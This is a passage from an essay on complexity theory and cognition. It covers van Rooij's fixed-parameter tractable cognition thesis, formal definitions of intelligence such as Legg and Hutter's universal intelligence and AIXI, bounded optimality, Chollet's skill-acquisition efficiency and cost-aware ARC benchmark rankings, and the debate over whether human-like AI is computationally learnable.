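Van Rooij uses complexity theory to criticise theories in psychology. A psychologist can describe a mental capacity as a function, stating which output a person produces for each input without yet specifying the method. According to the tractable cognition thesis, such a description can be correct only if a person could compute the function with realistic resources. In 2001 Marcello Frixione proposed that "realistic" should mean polynomial time, and van Rooij calls this version the P-Cognition thesis.

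*The Parameters of Educability* (2024) imposes nearly the same requirement. It accepts a model of a human cognitive ability only if the model states exactly what the ability achieves and a known polynomial-time method can achieve it. The paper cites the success of machine learning as strong evidence for this approach. That success shows how much efficient methods can do, but it is weaker evidence about which methods people use.

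Van Rooij thinks requiring polynomial time excludes too much. A problem may be hard only because of one aspect of the input, and in daily life that aspect may always be small. She therefore prefers Rod Downey and Michael Fellows's standard, fixed-parameter tractability. A problem meets this standard if a method can solve it in time f(k) × nᵃ, where n is the input length, k (the parameter) measures that aspect, and a is a fixed number. The factor f(k) may grow exponentially or faster, but it depends only on k.

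Her main example is a problem called Vertex Cover, which is NP-complete. In terms of the quarrelsome conference, the organiser has invited 400 philosophers and wants to know whether she can restore peace by withdrawing at most ten invitations. Trying every group of ten would mean checking 2.6 × 10¹⁹ groups, which takes about 800 years at a billion per second. But she can do it another way:

1. Pick any pair who quarrel. At least one of the two has to go.
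2. Consider both options separately, and in each case cross out every quarrel that involves the person who leaves.
3. In each case, pick another quarrelling pair from those left and do the same again.
4. Stop when no quarrels are left, or when ten people have gone.

Every round at most doubles the number of cases, so ten rounds produce no more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For each case, she only has to read through the list of quarrels. A longer guest list may give her more to read, but it doesn't add cases.

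The housing problem with 100 beds is the same problem with a larger parameter. Finding 100 guests who get along means withdrawing 300 invitations, so the exponential factor in the running time is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Whether the problem is hard in practice therefore depends on how many invitations may have to be withdrawn.

This doesn't work for every problem. Suppose the organiser wants to appoint ten stewards so that every guest either is a steward or knows one. This problem, called Dominating Set, is also NP-complete, but there is strong evidence that no method can make the explosion in running time depend only on the number of stewards.

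Under van Rooij's version, the FPT-Cognition thesis, human capacities must be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. She applies it to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, in which people accept or reject beliefs so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Positive constraints link beliefs that belong together, and negative constraints link beliefs that conflict. The problem is NP-hard, but van Rooij shows that it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of negative constraints. The theory could therefore be true of people whose beliefs involve only a few conflicts.

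Van Rooij notes that the thesis would be empty without the condition that the parameter is "small in practice", because every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the length of the whole input. Psychologists therefore have to show that the parameter is small for people. The definition of fixed-parameter tractability also allows running times with a factor such as 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which is infeasible to compute even for k = 10. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) replies that the running times of most known fixed-parameter algorithms grow reasonably with k.

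The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people sort things into categories, understand language, and reason about one another. In several cases, people manage tasks that the P-Cognition thesis would exclude but the fixed-parameter version allows. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks people find harder are not the ones with higher complexity. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) adopts van Rooij's approach to explain how people plan and reason about causes quickly, although the general forms of these tasks are NP-hard.

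### Minimal rationality

Christopher Cherniak had applied similar reasoning to rationality in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Philosophers often assumed that an ideally rational person makes every sound and apparently appropriate inference from her beliefs. Cherniak objected that she would have to solve logic problems that are intractable or even uncomputable. He required only that a rational person make some of these inferences, so someone can be rational without the logical omniscience that troubled Hintikka.

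Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, approve of the change but warn that lower standards don't always make a problem easier. They say that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true probably stays intractable even if a person's answer only has to be right more often than a coin toss. This is correct if she has to beat the coin by a fixed margin, say by being right 51 per cent of the time on every formula, because she could make such a method reliable by repeating it and taking the majority answer. But they require only a probability above one half, and an easy method exceeds one half by an exponentially small margin.

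Requiring a perfect answer doesn't always make a problem hard, either. If every clause of the formula contains at most two variables, a polynomial-time method always finds the right answer. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that psychologists have to prove that a revised theory is tractable, and shouldn't assume it is just because the theory requires less.

### The reply that people use heuristics

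Many cognitive scientists respond to an intractability result by saying that people don't compute the function exactly but use heuristics, quick methods that usually give a good answer. Dedre Gentner, for example, described analogy as finding the best match between two networks of ideas. That problem is NP-hard, so she and Arthur Markman suggested that people use a simplified process that may not find the best match.

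Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation inconsistent. The description of the capacity predicts that a person will find the best match, but the heuristic described as her method misses it for some pairs of networks. If experiments confirm the heuristic, the original function was the wrong description, and the theorist should replace it with the function the heuristic computes.

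They consider several ways to save the reply. One is to say that the heuristic is wrong on only finitely many inputs. But then a programmer could put the right answers to those inputs in a lookup table, check it first, and run the heuristic on everything else. This would be an exact polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

Another defence is that the heuristic's answer is always close to the right one. Suppose Thagard's theory is about 1,000 beliefs, and the heuristic never gets more than three of them wrong. Only about 167 million answers differ from a given answer in at most three places, and a computer could check them all. With n beliefs, the number grows like n³, so this would again give an exact polynomial-time method. The proof assumes that "close" means differing about few beliefs. It doesn't rule out a heuristic that satisfies nearly as many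 constraints as the best answer while disagreeing with it about hundreds of beliefs, and for many purposes that would be good enough.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes that people have a toolbox of heuristics, each suited to different situations. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that even if some tool always gives the right answer, a person still has to pick out that answer. If she could always do so in polynomial time, she could solve the original problem by trying every tool.

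These proofs rely on unlimited inputs, so they have the same weakness as growth rates in general. A person meets only finitely many problems in her life, and a heuristic could be right about all of them while failing on infinitely many others. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the theory should then be about the problems she does meet. Their argument from inconsistency is stronger because it doesn't depend on growth rates. If a theory and a heuristic give different answers to a problem small enough for an experiment, a psychologist can find out which one describes people.

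### Whether people solve NP-complete problems quickly

If people could solve every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, the tractable cognition thesis would be too strict. Aaronson doubts that they can, given how bad people are at factoring, and he even doubts that they can solve every problem in P. A polynomial-time method can tell whether a number is prime, but it is too elaborate for anyone to carry out without pencil and paper. He asks whether it is fair to allow pencil and paper but not a computer.

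People sometimes see at once what a search would never find. In Aaronson's example, they see that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Stating this pigeonhole principle as a logical formula takes about a million variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. It also takes 1,001 clauses requiring each pigeon to have a hole, and about 500 million forbidding two pigeons to share one. Since the 1980s, theorists have proved that large families of solvers, the programs that test such formulas, need exponential time for this one and others like it.

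The comparison is not quite fair to the solvers, because a person is told about pigeons and holes while the solver receives only the clauses. A person reading the clauses in random order, at one per second, would need 16 years to finish and would probably not notice that they were about counting.

The proofs about solvers also apply only to restricted kinds of reasoning. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that a method that can introduce new variables can prove the pigeonhole principle in a polynomial number of steps. AI provers have still more freedom, since they can state the principle for every n, prove it by induction, and apply it to 1,000. They may not need to prove it at all, because the main library for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, already contains it. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis are not limited to trying one arrangement after another. The example still shows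 how blind search differs from reasoning with general concepts, but this is no longer a difference between machines and people.

None of this shows that people or AI provers have a fast method for NP-complete problems. Aaronson asks how mathematicians have made so much progress if finding proofs is intractable in general, and suggests that they may favour problems with a special structure that makes them easier. The results of autumn 2026 fit this suggestion, since OpenAI's system left more than nine-tenths of its problems unsolved. Aaronson also asks what that structure is, and nobody has yet been able to say.

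## Definitions of intelligence with and without a limit on resources

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence as a formula. The best-known formula, by design, sets no limit on the agent's time, memory or program size. Other researchers include a limit in their definitions, but they differ in what they limit.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter begin *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by collecting definitions from psychologists. They take the common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To define this mathematically, they treat every task as a repeated exchange of symbols, in which the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should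 always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them.
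- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth. Legg and Hutter intend this as a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

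The score depends heavily on performing well across many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A trivial program that records which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

The weighting is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also admit that a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this dependence makes the measure entirely subjective.

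### Why the formula leaves resources out

Legg and Hutter discuss several definitions that mention efficiency, including that of Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources. They consider an efficiency requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on resources are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They object similarly to W. D. Smith's proposal to test agents only on problems in P, since an agent that could sometimes solve hard problems in NP would surely be more intelligent.

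They add that if a rat had human abilities, nobody would rank it above a human because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence by efficiency, but it doesn't refute the weaker view that a system needs some minimum efficiency to be intelligent at all, since both brains would meet that minimum.

The claim that limits are superfluous is not fully supported, because in the formula the environment waits for the agent to act. A brain simulated a million times too slowly therefore gets the same score as the original. Legg and Hutter could fix this by letting the environment move on at a fixed rate and counting a late agent as having done nothing. Speed would then affect the reward and need no separate mention, but using more memory or a longer program would still carry no penalty.

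They accept that consequence. In reply to Block, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. A table that could only converse might still score badly because, like Deep Blue, it would handle only one kind of task. But a table that covered enough kinds of task would count as highly intelligent.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which shorter programs will never finish, and no algorithm can determine that in general because the halting problem is undecidable.

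Although AIXI is uncomputable, a finite table of its actions for every history of up to N turns is computable, even if nobody knows the right entries. Total reward can't exceed 1, so the reward that AIXI can still expect after turn N shrinks towards zero in each environment as N grows. Since a finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight, a large enough table scores as close to AIXI as anyone likes. The main obstacles to a nearly perfect score for real machines are therefore the table's size and the difficulty of filling it in, rather than uncomputability.

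This undermines Legg and Hutter's remark that if feasible machines had an upper limit on Υ and people scored above it, people would have to contain something incomputable. Computable agents have no limit below AIXI's own score, so people scoring above the feasible limit would show only that they can do something no feasible machine can. Penrose could have drawn the same conclusion from the exponential-resources conjecture.

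Legg and Hutter do consider running time when they discuss how to turn the definition into a test. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so an environment with a short program counts as simple even if the program takes extremely long to run. They suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that doubling the time adds one bit. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test by generating environment programs at random and stopping those that ran too long. These changes penalize the environment's running time but not the agent's.

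### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable relative of AIXI, which he called AIXItl. The letters t and l stand for limits on the time and length of the programs it considers. It works as follows:

1. Fix a maximum length of l bits for the candidate programs, and a maximum of t steps for each to choose an action.
2. Require each candidate to propose an action and to state how much reward it expects.
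3. Before the first turn, search through all proofs up to some length, and keep only the candidates that provably never overestimate their reward.
4. On every turn, run all the remaining candidates for up to t steps each, and take the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

There are roughly 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each turn takes AIXItl time of order t × 2ˡ. Hutter proved that, by his standard of comparison, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward.

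If the candidates are at most 100 bits long (about twelve characters of text) and each may take a million steps, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years for each action. The search for proofs takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

AIXItl is another example of how little a growth rate reveals about a particular machine. For any fixed l, the factor 2ˡ is a constant, so AIXItl meets a standard based only on how running time grows with the length of the history. Its running time even has the form required for fixed-parameter tractability, with l as the parameter. But l would have to be tiny for AIXItl to be practical, and a program of twelve characters is too short to encode an interesting agent.

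### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed comparing a program with the others that could run on the same machine, because they thought it pointless to compare it with an ideal that no machine can reach. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it has to face.

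One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters on a conveyor belt by reading handwritten postcodes. Each letter reaches the sorting gate one second after the camera sees it. A careful program reads 99 per cent of postcodes correctly but takes three seconds, while a rough one reads 90 per cent correctly in half a second. The rough program is better because the careful one never finishes in time. On a machine four times as fast, the careful program takes only three-quarters of a second and is the better choice. The moving belt sets the time limit, so the definition needs no general line between reasonable and unreasonable running times.

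Strict bounded optimality is very hard to prove, since a program that wastes a single step might not be optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

They used this standard to deal with unknown deadlines. A designer can run a series of programs with time budgets of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, each the best for its budget, and keep the latest finished answer. If the deadline turns out to be T seconds, where T is at least 1, the first budget of at least T is less than 2T, and the budgets up to and including that one add up to less than 4T. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes the program with that budget before the deadline,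 even if the designer didn't know the deadline in advance.

Bounded optimality is useful to a designer but odd as a measure of intelligence, because it could rank a pocket calculator above a person. The calculator may already run the best possible program for its chip, while a person almost certainly doesn't make optimal use of a human brain. The definition also doesn't exclude the conversation table, which might well be the best program for passing a one-hour test on a machine with room for 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries and little processing power.

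### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it just by building in knowledge of the task or supplying huge amounts of training data. He therefore compares how far a system can generalise with how much prior knowledge and experience it needed. If two systems reach the same skill at a new game, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and practised less is more intelligent by this definition.

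The efficiency in Chollet's definition mainly concerns information, not running time. Chollet mentions efficient use of computation, time and energy as possible additions but leaves them out of the main formula. Legg and Hutter account for a similar kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns quickly, which they call "data efficient", misses less reward.

The definitions disagree about cases from earlier in the debate.

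| Definition | Conversation table | Brain simulated a million times too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | depends only on how many tasks it covers | as intelligent as the original |
| Bounded optimality | possibly the best program for a huge enough machine | probably a poor program for such slow hardware |
| Chollet's definition | unintelligent, because all its skill is built in | as intelligent as the original |

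Chollet's definition, like Block's argument, implies that the lookup table is not intelligent, and for a similar reason. The same reasoning applies to a table with six entries, because the objection is to where the skill came from, not how much storage it takes up. So although the definition centres on efficiency, it gives almost no support to a limit on time or memory.

### What changes when a ranking includes cost

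Chollet also created ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the original format, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public who had no training. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

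ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that could learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This goes beyond Chollet's original definition because it counts the cost of running the system.

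Counting cost as well as score can reverse the ranking of two systems. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without any neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public set at $0.000035 each. The 2025 winner scored higher, but the other program was more than 5,000 times cheaper per puzzle and solved far more puzzles per dollar, although the two were tested on different puzzles.

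Scores have since risen so much that both now look weak. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 per cent, and that three other teams passed the 85 per cent target. The competition required entrants to reach that target within fixed limits on computing.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the cost of whole test runs at different reasoning settings. Every run covers the same games, so dividing by the number of games would not change their order by cost. The standard setup lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

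| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With the adapter, the high setting scores best, but the maximum setting costs the least and scores only 1.3 points lower. More reasoning lowers the total cost because the model finishes the games in fewer moves. Measuring only the thinking time before each move would wrongly suggest that more reasoning raises the total cost.

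Much cheaper systems come close. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, achieved with an openly available language model and nine hours on one graphics processor. Even at $5 an hour, a high estimate of the rental price, those nine hours would cost $45. Astra's best run cost more than 400 times as much. The games were different, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but no plausible difference in difficulty would remove the gap in cost.

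How systems rank also depends on how much they are allowed to remember. According to Faisal, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter but 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent.

Cost per task is nearly the reverse of what Chollet proposed to measure, though it is sensible to report. It includes the price of running a system and omits the knowledge its developers built in and the data they trained it on. It also changes with the market, so if the price of graphics processors halves, every program that runs on them becomes cheaper but no more intelligent. The number of moves a player needs to master an unfamiliar game is closer to Chollet's idea of experience. GPT-6 Astra is already ahead by that measure, since ARC Prize found that it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

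### The cost of finding a program

A program can take little computation to run but a great deal to discover. Kalai suggested to Aaronson that this might be true of a program for passing the Turing Test. None of the definitions above directly counts the computation needed for the search. AIXItl is the exception in practice, because it repeats much of the search on every turn, which is why it is so slow.

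If the usual assumptions of cryptography are right, a short program can be quick to run but practically impossible to find. For example, a program that contains a secret key can decode messages almost instantly, but someone without the key has no practical way of finding that program, even if she knows it exists and can see as many examples of its output as she likes. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this idea to show that if certain problems such as factoring are hard, no polynomial-time method can learn every small logical formula from examples.

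Evolution is the obvious example of a successful search. Creationists compare it to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson answers that the expected time for the tornado to assemble the aircraft grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. In a 1972 letter to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel predicted that a mathematical theorem would show that physical laws acting on randomly distributed particles were overwhelmingly unlikely to form a human body within geological time.

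Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, though he notes that complexity theory can't settle the matter by calculation. Valiant has begun a theory of which behaviours can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, but it is far from showing whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

If a brain is in effect an efficient program, then evolution found one, so at least one physical process can do the search. Engineers may not be able to repeat it, since evolution had a whole planet to work with. Language models are more direct evidence against Kalai's suggestion. Developers adjusted parameters to fit text and found programs that pass a fifteen-minute Turing Test, without anything like a search through all possible programs. The suggestion may still be true of a much stricter test.

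### Whether learning to behave like a human is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, which is close to Kalai's suggestion. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

They imagine an engineer in an ideal position. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and may collect as many examples as she has time for of situations and what people did in them. In polynomial time, she has to produce a program of limited size that matches human behaviour in new situations more often than chance, by a margin that does not vanish too quickly as the situations become more complex. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues regard these conditions as generous, so they think that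 if she can't succeed, no real engineer can. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that some method always lets her succeed in polynomial time.
2. Take a source of examples about which we know only that either a small program predicts it perfectly, or no small program predicts it better than chance.
3. Give examples from this source to her method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, the source is predictable, and if not, it isn't.
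4. Telling these two kinds of source apart is NP-hard, as Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.
5. So her method would solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time with the help of random choices, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is impossible.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out in reply that the informal argument is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a polynomial-time program can sample. The proof therefore shows at most that no method can learn from every such source, and human behaviour might be one of the easier ones. Similarly, a proof that no fast method can house the guests of every possible conference wouldn't show that this year's guests are hard to house.

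Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning can produce human-level AI, and he agrees that nothing guarantees it. But he sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for each learning system favouring some patterns over others. A system whose bias happens to suit human behaviour could learn that behaviour well and fail on most other sources.

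Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as a result about people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues could fairly challenge critics to prove tractability, since nobody has identified the structure that makes human behaviour easy to learn, but this wouldn't prove intractability. Critics can't meet the challenge just by assuming the tractable cognition thesis, that human capacities need only realistic resources, because the predictable sources in step 2 also come from small programs, which are hard to find. The theorem therefore supports a version of Kalai's suggestion for some sources of behaviour, but nobody has connected those sources with human beings.

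The engineer's target is also very low. Guessing that people will answer "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" beats chance, and language models predict human text far better than chance across a huge range of subjects. These successes can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows without limit, but they suggest that human behaviour is unlike the sources that make the problem hard. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues can still call the models decoys, on the grounds that they match human behaviour but don't think as people do. That charge needs evidence about how the models work, which the theorem doesn't provide, because the engineer's task was only to match behaviour.
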